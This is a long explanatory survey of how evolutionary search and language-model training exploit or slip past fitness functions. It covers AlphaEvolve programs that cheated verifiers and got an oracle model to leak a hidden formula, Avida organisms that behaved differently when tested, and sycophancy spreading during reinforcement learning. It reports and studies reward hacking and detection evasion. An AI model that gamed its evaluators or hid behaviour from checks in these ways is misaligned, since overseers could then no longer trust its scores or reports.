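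The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them can pass below it, where no network exists. At a link density of 1/2, the minimum triangle density is 0, and at 2/3 it is 2/9, or about 0.222. Halfway between these points, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as it could.

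Georgiev and colleagues noticed the error because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that always hold. Removing links never adds triangles, so each point also gives an upper limit on the minimum triangle density at every lower link density. Adding links raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in link density, which gives a limit at every higher link density. With only the two networks in the example, the new verifier would assign 0.222 to the halfway point. That estimate is poor, but it is not below the true minimum, and only a better network can lower it. With this verifier, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

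The mathematicians could catch this cheat because the problem's true minimum was already known. On an open problem, a score slightly below the true minimum would look like a discovery.

### A verifier that could be talked round

Georgiev and colleagues also tried a game in which the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function and could themselves consult a language model. A program gained 1,000 units for a correct answer. It lost 1 unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and 10 each time it put a simple question to an "oracle", a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it.

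Testing one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the team used a very cheap model. At first the evolved programs sent the oracle sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later their questions sometimes made the oracle repeat the formula in its reply, and the best programs just became quicker at triggering this.

The team then allowed only the answers "yes" and "no", and counted anything else as "yes". That closed the leak, but the cheap model still got many answers wrong, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the team had hoped.

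### What stricter verifiers cost

In several other problems, Georgiev and colleagues chose the verifier to prevent exploits they could foresee. Each choice had a price:

| Weak point | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors when locating where a function last changes sign | Exact arithmetic with fractions | Slower than ordinary computer arithmetic |
| Rounding errors when checking whether a point lies on a line | Only whole-number points, and lines with rational slope and intercept | Excludes some possible arrangements |
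| Nearly parallel cylinders that exploit numerical inaccuracy | Check contacts only inside a cube with sides of length 100 | Excludes arrangements that touch further out |
| Small errors in the volume of a shape that must slide round corners | Count only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor | A guaranteed volume of 1.81, where the best estimate is 1.84 |

Speed matters because the search scores many candidates. A reasonable compromise is to search with a fast verifier and check the best results with a strict one. For the touching spheres, the team accepted an arrangement with a tiny numerical error, then proved mathematically that an exact one exists. The strict check catches false discoveries, but it doesn't stop the search from wasting time on them. If the fast verifier has a large loophole, every candidate that reaches the strict one may be worthless.

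### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave three months' access to AlphaEvolve to eleven mathematicians who had not helped build it. They ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems, and several published papers on what they found. Reward hacking was a frequent failure, and one participant remarked that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating.

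AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but one program it evolved exploited that function by defining a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". The program was written in Python, whose standard length function runs code from the object being measured, so such a list can give any length. Copying the submitted values into an ordinary list before measuring them would close this loophole. GenProg's php patches had a similar advantage because the patched program ran its own test.

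Random mutation would hardly ever produce that trick, because it takes several lines of correct code that are useless until all of them are present. A language model can write them all at once, so a designer can't assume that an exploit is too complicated to appear.

Bäuerle and colleagues added two safeguards to the interface. Users can run an experiment briefly in a sandbox before committing to days of computation. A critique agent, which is a language model with a list of known reward hacks, looks for weaknesses in the set-up before the experiment starts. Participants found the agent helpful, but hacks remained common. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many hacks the agent caught or missed, and they acknowledge that the evidence for such tools is limited. Because the agent works from known hacks, it is least likely to help with new ones.

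The participants relied mainly on observation. They began with short runs, looked at pictures of the constructions instead of reading programs that could exceed a thousand lines, and corrected the evaluation function before running an experiment for days.

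## Selection for traits the fitness function does not mention

The exploits described so far all raised a score. Selection can also spread traits the score does not measure, and even traits the experimenter is trying to remove. Charles Ofria encountered this problem in Avida, a digital world he helped create, when he tried to stop his organisms from copying themselves faster.

### Ofria's experiment in Avida

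Avida's organisms are short programs that copy their own code, with occasional mutations. They also receive numbers as inputs, and those that perform certain tasks with the numbers run faster, so they copy themselves faster.

Ofria wanted to know how organisms adapt to a high mutation rate. One way is to evolve code that mutations are less likely to damage. But organisms also improve by performing more tasks, which would hide this effect, so he tried to block those improvements. According to Lehman and colleagues, his system paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent and kept the rest.

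Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved code that stopped them copying themselves when those inputs appeared. They seemed not to reproduce at all in the test, so the system kept them. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

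He then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms that got through performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking no faster than its parent. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so an organism that passed once by luck could leave exact copies that inherited the task and were never tested.

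The third version worked. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Because the system now measured how fast organisms really reproduced, they could no longer escape deletion by copying slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere, or by performing a task half the time. Comparing each organism with its ancestors, not just its parent, probably mattered too, because a lineage can otherwise get faster through many gains that are each too small to notice.

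### Why a screen is a selection pressure

Selection can produce this behaviour without any organism knowing about the test. Suppose 1,000 mutants copy themselves faster than their parents, and one of them happens to stop when it receives the test inputs. The screen deletes the other 999, so that mutant's share of the fast mutants rises from 0.1% to 100%. It then multiplies without competition from the others. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way.

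Anything that determines which organisms leave copies is part of selection, even if the experimenter keeps it separate from the fitness function. This includes Ofria's screen, which he thought of as a control that would hold one variable constant. A screen selects against the trait it detects and just as strongly for any version of the trait it misses.

This also explains why the screen seemed to work at first. The mutants that could get past it were rare, and they needed time to appear and multiply. If Ofria had stopped the experiment during the level period, he would have concluded the screen worked.

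His final fix was possible because he could measure every organism where it lived. A screen is needed when that is too expensive or too dangerous, and the test will then always differ in some way from ordinary conditions.

### Useless code

Ofria originally asked about traits that make organisms robust to mutation. A fitness function scores a candidate, but a lineage lasts only if the candidate's offspring are good too. Two programs with the same score can differ greatly in how often their offspring work, and selection will favour the one whose offspring usually do, although the score doesn't measure this. Biologists call this second-order selection.

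In genetic programming, evolved programs often fill up with code that does nothing, such as instructions that add zero or branches that never run. Researchers call this bloat. One explanation is that useless code protects the useful part from crossover. If all 20 instructions of a program matter, a crossover that replaces one random instruction always hits an important one. If the program also contains 180 useless instructions, the crossover hits an important one only one time in ten. Both programs produce the same output and get the same score, but the padded one has more working offspring.

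This protection depends on how the algorithm makes changes. If every instruction has its own fixed chance of mutating, the 20 useful ones mutate just as often with padding as without it.

Bloat can also be explained without protection. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli pointed out in 1997 that far more long programs than short ones produce any given behaviour, so a search moving among equally good programs will tend to drift towards longer ones. Several causes may contribute to bloat in the same run, and a graph of program length over time can't distinguish them.

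Bloat wastes computing time and makes programs hard to read. The usual remedies are to limit program length or to penalize length in the fitness function, which is called parsimony pressure.

### Mutation rates

If organisms can pass on their own mutation rate, selection acts on the rate too. In 2008 Jeff Clune and colleagues tested in Avida whether evolution would find the rate that produces the fastest adaptation. They first ran populations at many fixed rates to identify that rate, then let the rate evolve. The evolved rates were far below it across a wide range of settings.

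Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a parent with a low mutation rate has healthier offspring right away. The advantage of a high rate is an occasional improvement, which may come many generations later. By then, lineages with low rates may have taken over.

Clune and colleagues suspected that the shape of the fitness landscape was keeping the evolved mutation rates too low. They built a simple landscape without valleys, where a lineage never has to get worse before it can get better, and populations there evolved mutation rates close to the best. When they added valleys, the evolved rates were again too low.

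An engineer might let an algorithm set its own mutation rate to avoid tuning it by hand. These experiments suggest that the algorithm may gradually lower the rate until it stops searching. The engineer would not see this in the fitness scores, because the current population would keep scoring well.

### Survival of the flattest

If the experimenter fixes the mutation rate at a high level, organisms can't evolve a lower one, but they can still evolve code that mutations rarely damage. Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and colleagues showed in 2001 that this can be a bigger advantage than copying quickly.

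Wilke and colleagues began with 40 ancestors in Avida and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common genotype from the low-rate population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common genotype from the high-rate population. They then had the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower genotype won once the mutation rate was high enough.

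A made-up example shows how the result can switch. Suppose the fast genotype makes 1.5 copies in the time the slow one makes one, but 90% of mutations ruin the fast genotype's offspring, compared with 50% for the slow one. If each offspring has *U* mutations on average, scattered at random, the fast genotype produces 1.5 × *e*^(−0.9*U*) undamaged offspring in that time and the slow one produces *e*^(−0.5*U*).

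| Average mutations per offspring | Undamaged offspring, fast genotype | Undamaged offspring, slow genotype |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

On a fitness landscape, the fast genotype sits on a high, narrow peak, and the slow one sits on a lower, flatter hill, where most mutations have little effect on fitness. Wilke and colleagues therefore called the effect "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, the slower genotype won in all 12 pairs, so predictions based only on copying speed would have been wrong.

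### Costly genes that overlap vital ones

Robustness can also protect a trait that lowers an organism's own fitness. Antoine Frénoy had taken overlapping genes for a quirk of the software, but they turned out to be an example of this. In 2013 Frénoy, François Taddei and Dusan Misevic published experiments with Aevol, a digital world whose organisms have genomes organised much like those of bacteria. The organisms could secrete a substance that benefited their neighbours, but making it lowered their own fitness.

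In some populations, cheaters that stopped secreting did not spread, even though secretion lowers an organism's own fitness. The genes for secretion in these populations overlapped with genes for metabolism, which the organism needs to reproduce, or shared the signals that switch those genes on, so a mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too, and selection removed the mutant. This arrangement was more likely to evolve when secretion reduced fitness more.

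Selection acted against the burden of secretion in these populations the whole time. It couldn't easily remove secretion without harming other traits, because few mutations affected secretion alone.

### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published an equation in 1970 that describes how selection changes the average of any trait, whether or not the trait affects fitness. For parents with fitness *w* (their number of offspring) and trait value *z*, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

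Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) / w̄

A bar and E both mean an average over the parents. The first part of the equation, the covariance Cov(*w*, *z*), measures selection. It is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*, and it is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The second part measures transmission. In it, Δ*z* is the average difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's.

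Suppose four parents have 1, 1, 2 and 4 offspring. All but the first have a trait, coded as 1, that the fitness function ignores.

| Parent | Offspring (*w*) | Trait (*z*) | *w* × *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

The covariance is 1.75 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.25. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a change of 0.125, so the average trait rises from 0.75 to 0.875. Counting gives the same answer, since seven of the eight offspring have a parent with the trait. If a mutation then removes the trait from one of those seven, the transmission part is −0.125, and the average stays at 0.75.

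The equation describes how a trait changes in any population, but it doesn't show why the trait went up. The trait might help parents reproduce, or it might be common among parents that reproduce for other reasons. The equation also can't forecast anything by itself, because using it requires the numbers of offspring.

In 1993, Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell described a clear case of a trait spreading without any benefit. In one test problem, a string of 64 bits earned points only for complete blocks of eight ones. A string that completed a block left many copies, and any zeros elsewhere in the string spread with it. Forrest and Mitchell called this hitchhiking, a term from population genetics. Hitchhiking slowed the search because those zeros replaced ones that other strings already had and that were needed to complete the remaining blocks.

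Lee Altenberg applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms in 1995. The trait in his version could be any property of a candidate that a researcher might want to measure. He used the equation to argue that good scores among the parents don't alone explain why a genetic algorithm makes progress. Progress also depends on how parents' scores relate to their offspring's scores, and this relationship depends on the effects of mutation and crossover.

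The equation can also be used to set the strength of a penalty on program length. If selection is proportional to the score, subtracting *c* × length from every score changes the covariance between score and length to Cov(score, length) − *c* × Var(length), where Var is the variance. This is zero when *c* = Cov(score, length) / Var(length). In *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy* (2008), Riccardo Poli and Nicholas McPhee proposed recalculating *c* in each generation, which keeps the average length roughly constant without anyone having to guess the size of the penalty.

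### The same equation in language-model training

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the foxes to illustrate what may happen when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. It calls a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it.

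Their population consists of all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer, each with the probability that the model currently gives it. One update of the model changes these probabilities. If ω is a pair's new probability divided by its old one, and *s* is how much of the trait the pair shows, the average trait changes by

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ωΔ*s*)

This is the Price equation with ω in place of the number of offspring. There is no need to divide by the mean because ω always averages one. In the example with four parents, ω would be 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.

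The transmission part is zero for traits that are visible in an answer. An update changes how likely the model is to give a flattering answer, but not how flattering that answer is. The transmission part can matter for traits inside the model, such as a pattern of activity that represents a concept, because an update may change how the model represents that concept.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy problem with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the answers, and some answers also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive, became less common when it was negative, and could not spread when no answer had it.

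### The sycophancy test

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options per question. Most prompts included a suggestion from a user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward only for choosing the correct option, whether or not that option matched the suggestion. They varied how often the suggestion was right, and trained three models in each condition on 1,600 questions, with eight answers per question.

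The sycophancy test consisted of 512 new questions, each asked twice with a different wrong suggestion from the user. The score is how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it than when the user suggested another. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Suggestions correct in training | Reward for always copying | Models that ended up copying nearly every wrong suggestion |
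|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 2 of 3 |

The models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly when tested without suggestions, so a model this small could easily do the task.

Copying resembles Sims's falling creatures more than Belyaev's floppy ears. A model that can't yet do arithmetic gets an average reward of 0.25 by guessing and 0.90 by copying suggestions that are right 90% of the time. The reward function has no term for copying, but copying appeared only in conditions where it earned more than guessing. Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, but their definition of hitchhiking covers shortcuts like this one as well as traits with no effect on reward. Their toy problem is a purer example of a trait with no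 effect on reward.

Estimates from the Price equation differed from the measured change in sycophancy by less than 0.016, averaged over the three models in each condition. The equation is true by definition, so this close match confirms that Soubki and colleagues can estimate its terms well from a sample of answers. As they acknowledge, it is not a successful forecast, because calculating ω requires the updated model. They could not have used the equation to predict which of the three models trained on half-correct suggestions would start copying.

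In a second experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a larger model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They kept the transmission part at zero by training only the layers above the one they were measuring. Features that were more active in correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that were more active in wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, though accuracy kept improving after that. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Developers who train a whole model can't freeze layers this way, so they would also have to check whether a feature still means the same thing after each update.

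### Penalising a trait

Soubki and colleagues recommend checking for unwanted traits throughout training instead of only at the end. They also suggest, but did not test, subtracting λ*s* from the reward, where *s* measures the unwanted trait and λ is the size of the penalty. This penalty has the same form as parsimony pressure in genetic programming, with the trait in place of program length.

They cite Price's papers and Altenberg's 1995 work on genetic algorithms, so the equation counts as inherited. They don't cite Forrest and Mitchell on hitchhiking, or Poli and McPhee on choosing a penalty, so those two count as rediscovered. Poli and McPhee's formula would need some adaptation because it assumes that the number of copies is proportional to the score, and ω isn't proportional to the reward.

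A penalty also requires a way to detect the trait, which makes it a screen like Ofria's. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that penalising detected misbehaviour can favour undetected misbehaviour. Hochberg cites Ofria's experiment as a precedent, so this argument also draws on earlier work.

### Blind mutation and directed updates

A model in training has no genes and does not reproduce, which Hochberg lists among the limits of comparing training to evolution. The Price equation still applies, because it requires only a set of things whose frequencies change. Whether conclusions from digital evolution also apply to training depends on how those changes happen.

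Mutations occur regardless of whether they help. In Mitchell's genetic algorithm, for example, every bit has the same chance of flipping. Reinforcement learning, however, usually changes a language model through gradient updates, which adjust all the trainable weights at once in the direction that should increase expected reward. Training therefore helps create rewarded behaviour, while selection can only preserve behaviour that has already appeared.

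Ofria's screen worked until his organisms happened to acquire mutations that got them past it. Gradient training may need less luck, since each update can strengthen a weak tendency slightly. But it still depends on chance, because it learns from answers that the model happened to produce. A reward can't directly affect a behaviour that never appears in those answers.

### Behaviours that share weights

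In a genetic algorithm, a candidate's number of offspring usually depends on its own score, whereas training a language model on one answer also changes the probability of others, because the same weights produce them all.

In the sycophancy test, for example, every suggestion in the 512 questions was wrong, so an answer that followed one would have earned no reward. Training still made such answers more likely, because copying had been rewarded on other questions. If ω simply tracked the reward for each answer, the equation would have predicted less copying on these questions. Looking for hitchhikers by checking which traits go with high reward could therefore miss a trait that spreads from one kind of prompt to another.

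In a neural network, nearly every weight contributes to many behaviours, so changing one behaviour normally affects others. For example, Jose and Stastny's cheating models also behaved worse outside programming. Frénoy's overlapping genes are the closest parallel in digital evolution.

*Physics of RL* explores this kind of transfer in a mathematical toy model. It examines when training favours "reward-seeking", which here means that a model reasons about how to earn reward instead of just doing what has earned reward before. The equations resemble replicator dynamics, the standard description of how selection changes frequencies, in which a type grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The toy model adds that practice improves each approach and that improvement in one training environment carries over to similar ones.

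In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it works better from the start, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up. With many environments, a general approach can benefit from practice in all of them. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still take over if training included more environments. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as more specific skills. The post warns against taking the model's details too seriously and proposes testing it on small language models.

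Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, with the aim of replacing verbal arguments about which traits training selects for. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on real models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. It would help developers find out which pressure to change, since the Price equation alone can show that a trait is spreading without identifying the cause.

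### One model or many

Bloat as protection, low mutation rates and survival of the flattest all depend on competition between lineages. Lineages whose offspring fail die out, and protected ones replace them. Ordinary training repeatedly updates one model, so there are no rival lineages for this kind of selection to act on, and developers, not the model, set the size of the updates.

Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported in 2016 that neural networks trained on small batches of data, which make the updates noisier, tend to end up where small changes to the weights matter little. This resembles survival of the flattest but has a different cause. The noise pushes a single network around until it reaches a place where the noise has less effect.

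Developers sometimes select among whole models, and then the argument from evolution applies much more directly. Hochberg gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before it released Llama 4. Any trait more common among the variants with the most votes had an advantage, whether or not anyone at Meta was looking for it.

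## Fitness landscapes and why search gets stuck

A fitness function can give its highest score to the solution the designer wants and still fail, because evolution reaches a solution through a series of other candidates, each of which has to survive selection. Two fitness functions with the same best candidate can therefore produce different results if they score the other candidates differently.

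### A trap function

The simplest way to search a landscape is hill climbing, which keeps one candidate, flips a random bit, and accepts the change if the score goes up. Trap functions are test problems on which this method fails. In the example below, a 20-bit string consists of five blocks of four bits, and the number of ones in each block determines that block's score.

| Ones in the block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
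|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best string is all ones, which scores 20. But in a block with one or two ones, the only way to raise the score is to remove a one. A hill climber that starts with at most two ones in every block therefore ends with 20 zeros and a score of 15. It stays there because any single flip lowers the score by one point.

Some random starting strings do better. A block ends up as four ones if it starts that way (a chance of 1/16), or if it starts with three ones (1/4) and the climber flips the zero before any of the ones (1/4). The total chance is 1/8 per block. About half of all runs end at exactly 15, the average is 15.6, and one run in 32,768 finds the best string.

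This landscape is deceptive because, over most of it, higher scores lead away from the best solution. Running the search longer hardly helps, because a block of zeros can improve only if all four bits mutate at once. At Mitchell's mutation rate of one in a thousand per bit, this happens to a given block about once in a trillion copies.

A genetic algorithm has better odds because about six strings in a random population of 100 will already have any given block complete, and crossover can combine complete blocks into one string. This depends on each block's four bits being adjacent, because crossover would usually split a block whose bits are far apart. Novelty search handles deception by ignoring the score and selecting candidates that behave in new ways.

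### Ruggedness

In the trap function, bits affect each other only within a block. Stuart Kauffman's NK model has an adjustable amount of interaction. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes And Its Application to Maturation*, used it to study how antibodies improve during an infection. N is the number of bits, and K is the number of other bits that influence what each bit contributes to fitness:

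W = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*_N) / N

The contribution *w*ᵢ depends on bit *i* and on K other bits. The model assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to each of the 2^(K+1) possible combinations of these K + 1 bits. In Kauffman and Weinberger's smallest example, N is 3 and K is 2, so every bit affects every contribution.

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
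| Fitness | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The string 100 has contributions 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average to a fitness of 0.83. Flipping its last bit changes all three contributions and lowers the fitness to 0.40. The landscape has two peaks, 100 and 111. A hill climber that starts at 001 can only go up through 011 to 111, so it never finds the best string, 100.

Kauffman and Weinberger also simulated uphill walks from random strings of 96 bits, on 100 landscapes for each value of K. These are some of the averages for the version in which neighbouring bits interact:

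| K | Steps before reaching a peak | Fitness of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 45.2 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

When bits don't interact, each can take the better of two random fitness values, which averages two thirds. A little interaction helps because it gives search more combinations to choose from. With a lot of interaction, walks are short and end on low peaks.

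When every bit affects every other, a string's fitness gives no information about its neighbours' fitness. The probability that a string is a peak, meaning fitter than all N of its neighbours, is therefore 1/(N + 1), so a landscape has 2^N/(N + 1) peaks on average. For 16 bits, this gives 3,855. Kauffman and Weinberger counted 4,370 and could not explain the difference, but both numbers are far above the 26 they counted for K = 2.

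One consequence is a "complexity catastrophe". As fully interacting strings get longer, the peaks that a walk can reach get closer to 0.5, the average fitness of a random string, although the best string doesn't seem to get worse. An engineer who wants to improve a design by small changes should therefore avoid making every part depend on every other. Real landscapes are usually less rugged than the fully random one, because a small change to an organism or a robot often has a small effect.

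### Neutrality

A mutation is neutral if it doesn't change fitness. Neutral mutations connect genotypes into plateaus, and a population can drift across a plateau until it reaches a genotype that a further mutation can improve. The NK model has practically no neutrality, because each genotype's fitness is an average of random numbers and two such averages are almost never equal.

A search that accepts only improvements can't cross a plateau. Forrest and Mitchell's problem has large plateaus because it rewards a block of eight bits only when all eight are ones. They compared their genetic algorithm with several hill climbers on a 64-bit version and expected the genetic algorithm to win. The climbers that accepted only improvements failed to solve it in 256,000 evaluations, but one that also accepted equal scores needed about 6,200, roughly a tenth of what the genetic algorithm needed.

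### Avida's hardest logic function

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether evolution needs rewards for intermediate steps. Organisms ran faster if they performed any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and outputs a one wherever they agree. Avida's only logic instruction was "nand", and EQU takes at least five nands coordinated with many other instructions. The simplest functions doubled an organism's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

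| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The last group failed even though its populations tested more genotypes than those in the first group, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. EQU evolved in at least one population whichever one or two functions went unrewarded, so no particular stepping stone was essential.

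Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage from its ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. The lineage took 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half. One of these destroyed the ability to perform a simple function, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, it could no longer do so, which showed that EQU depended on that mutation.

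A hill climber would have rejected that mutation. In Avida, an organism with half the fitness still copies itself, only more slowly, and can leave offspring before a competitor replaces it. Populations can therefore cross fitness valleys, but only 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation in the step just before it.

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They answered that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a good answer for biology, but engineers with a new problem have a harder task, because they may not know which intermediate skills to reward. Lenski and colleagues already knew that all nine functions could be built from the same instruction.

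### The spinning robots

A solution is also easier to find if many genotypes produce it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. They wanted to know whether evolution would find the textbook way to drive towards a light, which is to connect each sensor to the opposite wheel. More light on the left then speeds up the right wheel, which turns the robot left.

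Some of the robots backed into the light, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Lehman and colleagues report that an extremely large part of the search space produces spinning. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the connections and takes up only a tiny part of the space.

The population was also very small. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes eight robots that passed genes to one another as they worked on an electrified floor, with no central computer choosing parents. If a third of all controllers spun and one in a thousand used the textbook method, eight random controllers would include a spinner 96% of the time and a textbook controller less than 1% of the time.

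Spinning had practical advantages too. It still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The experiment can't separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of the region's size. Starting with a population of textbook controllers could help separate them. If spinning still took over, its practical advantages would be at least part of the reason.

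### Fitness-distance correlation

Researchers would like to recognise a difficult landscape without running evolution on it many times. Forrest and Jones (1995) proposed a measure called fitness-distance correlation. For a sample of candidates, one records each candidate's fitness F and its distance D from the best solution, usually the number of bits in which they differ. The measure is

*r* = Cov(F, D) / (S_F × S_D)

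where S_F and S_D are the standard deviations. A value below −0.15 suggests an easy problem, because fitness rises as candidates get closer to the best solution. A value above 0.15 suggests a misleading one. For values in between, the researcher looks at a scatter plot of fitness against distance.

For counting ones, *r* is −1. For a random block of the trap function, the covariance is 0.375 and the standard deviations are 1.10 and 1, so *r* is 0.34. Five blocks together give the same value. The measure correctly classifies the trap as misleading. Forrest and Jones found that it also agreed with how genetic algorithms performed on many other problems, including some where the results had surprised people.

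Calculating it requires already knowing the best solution, so it can help explain why a test problem is hard, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether an unsolved problem will be hard.

Fitness distance correlation can also be wrong about how hard a problem is. Altenberg (1997), in *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis*, built a problem in which fitness falls as the number of switches between zeros and ones along the string rises. Flipping every bit leaves the number of switches unchanged, so for every string near the best one there is an equally fit string far from it. The correlation between fitness and distance from the best string is therefore nearly zero, and Altenberg adjusted the scores so that a scatter plot of the two showed no pattern either. Yet a genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation found the best 24-bit string in all 200 runs, after testing about 0.3% of the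 possible strings. With 50 bits it succeeded in 41% of runs, after testing about a billionth of them. Crossover can join a long stretch of ones from one parent to a long stretch from another, and counting the bits that differ doesn't measure how easy this is.

*Fitness distance correlation and Ridge functions* (Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith, 1998) describes functions that the measure rates as highly misleading, although both a genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber solved them easily. In a typical 20-bit ridge function, most strings score 20 minus their number of ones. The exceptions form a path from all zeros to all ones, filling in ones from left to right, and each string on it scores 20 plus its number of ones. Away from the path, fitness falls as strings get closer to the best one, all ones. Only 21 of about a million strings are on the path, so the correlation is almost +1. But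 a hill climber removes ones until it meets the path, then follows it to the top. A scatter plot of fitness against distance doesn't reveal the path either, because it would look the same if the high scores belonged to unconnected strings with the same numbers of ones.

Both counterexamples show that difficulty depends on the search method as well as the scores. Terry Jones had already argued for "one operator, one landscape" in the thesis *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search* (1995), because mutation and crossover make different candidates neighbours. When Altenberg calculated distance by the number of crossovers instead of the number of differing bits, the measure correctly predicted that the problem would be easy.

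### How much the designer builds in

A designer can make a landscape easier to climb by putting more knowledge of the solution into the fitness function. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) classifies fitness functions by how much of this knowledge they require.

| Class | What earns fitness | Knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching correct outputs supplied by the designer | Very high |
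| Behavioural | Acting in specified ways | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill at first, then more of the task | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of actions and results | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than other robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | The final result only | Very low |

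In the 1990s, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved a small wheeled robot to drive around without hitting walls. At each moment the robot scored V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − *i*), where V is the average wheel speed, Δv is the difference between the two wheels' speeds, and *i* is the strongest signal from its distance sensors, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle factor keeps the robot from scoring well by spinning fast on the spot, and the last factor penalises staying close to walls.

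That score guides evolution from the start, because even a clumsy robot gets some points. But it also specifies how the robot should move, and a similar score would have penalised Watson and Ficici's spinners. An aggregate function leaves evolution free to find unexpected solutions, but the first random controllers may all score zero. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem.

Nelson and colleagues report that the most complex behaviours evolved by the time of their survey combined three or four simpler ones, and that the fitness function often limited further progress. They add that failed attempts probably went unpublished, so their survey can't show how often each class of fitness function works.

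### Staged tasks

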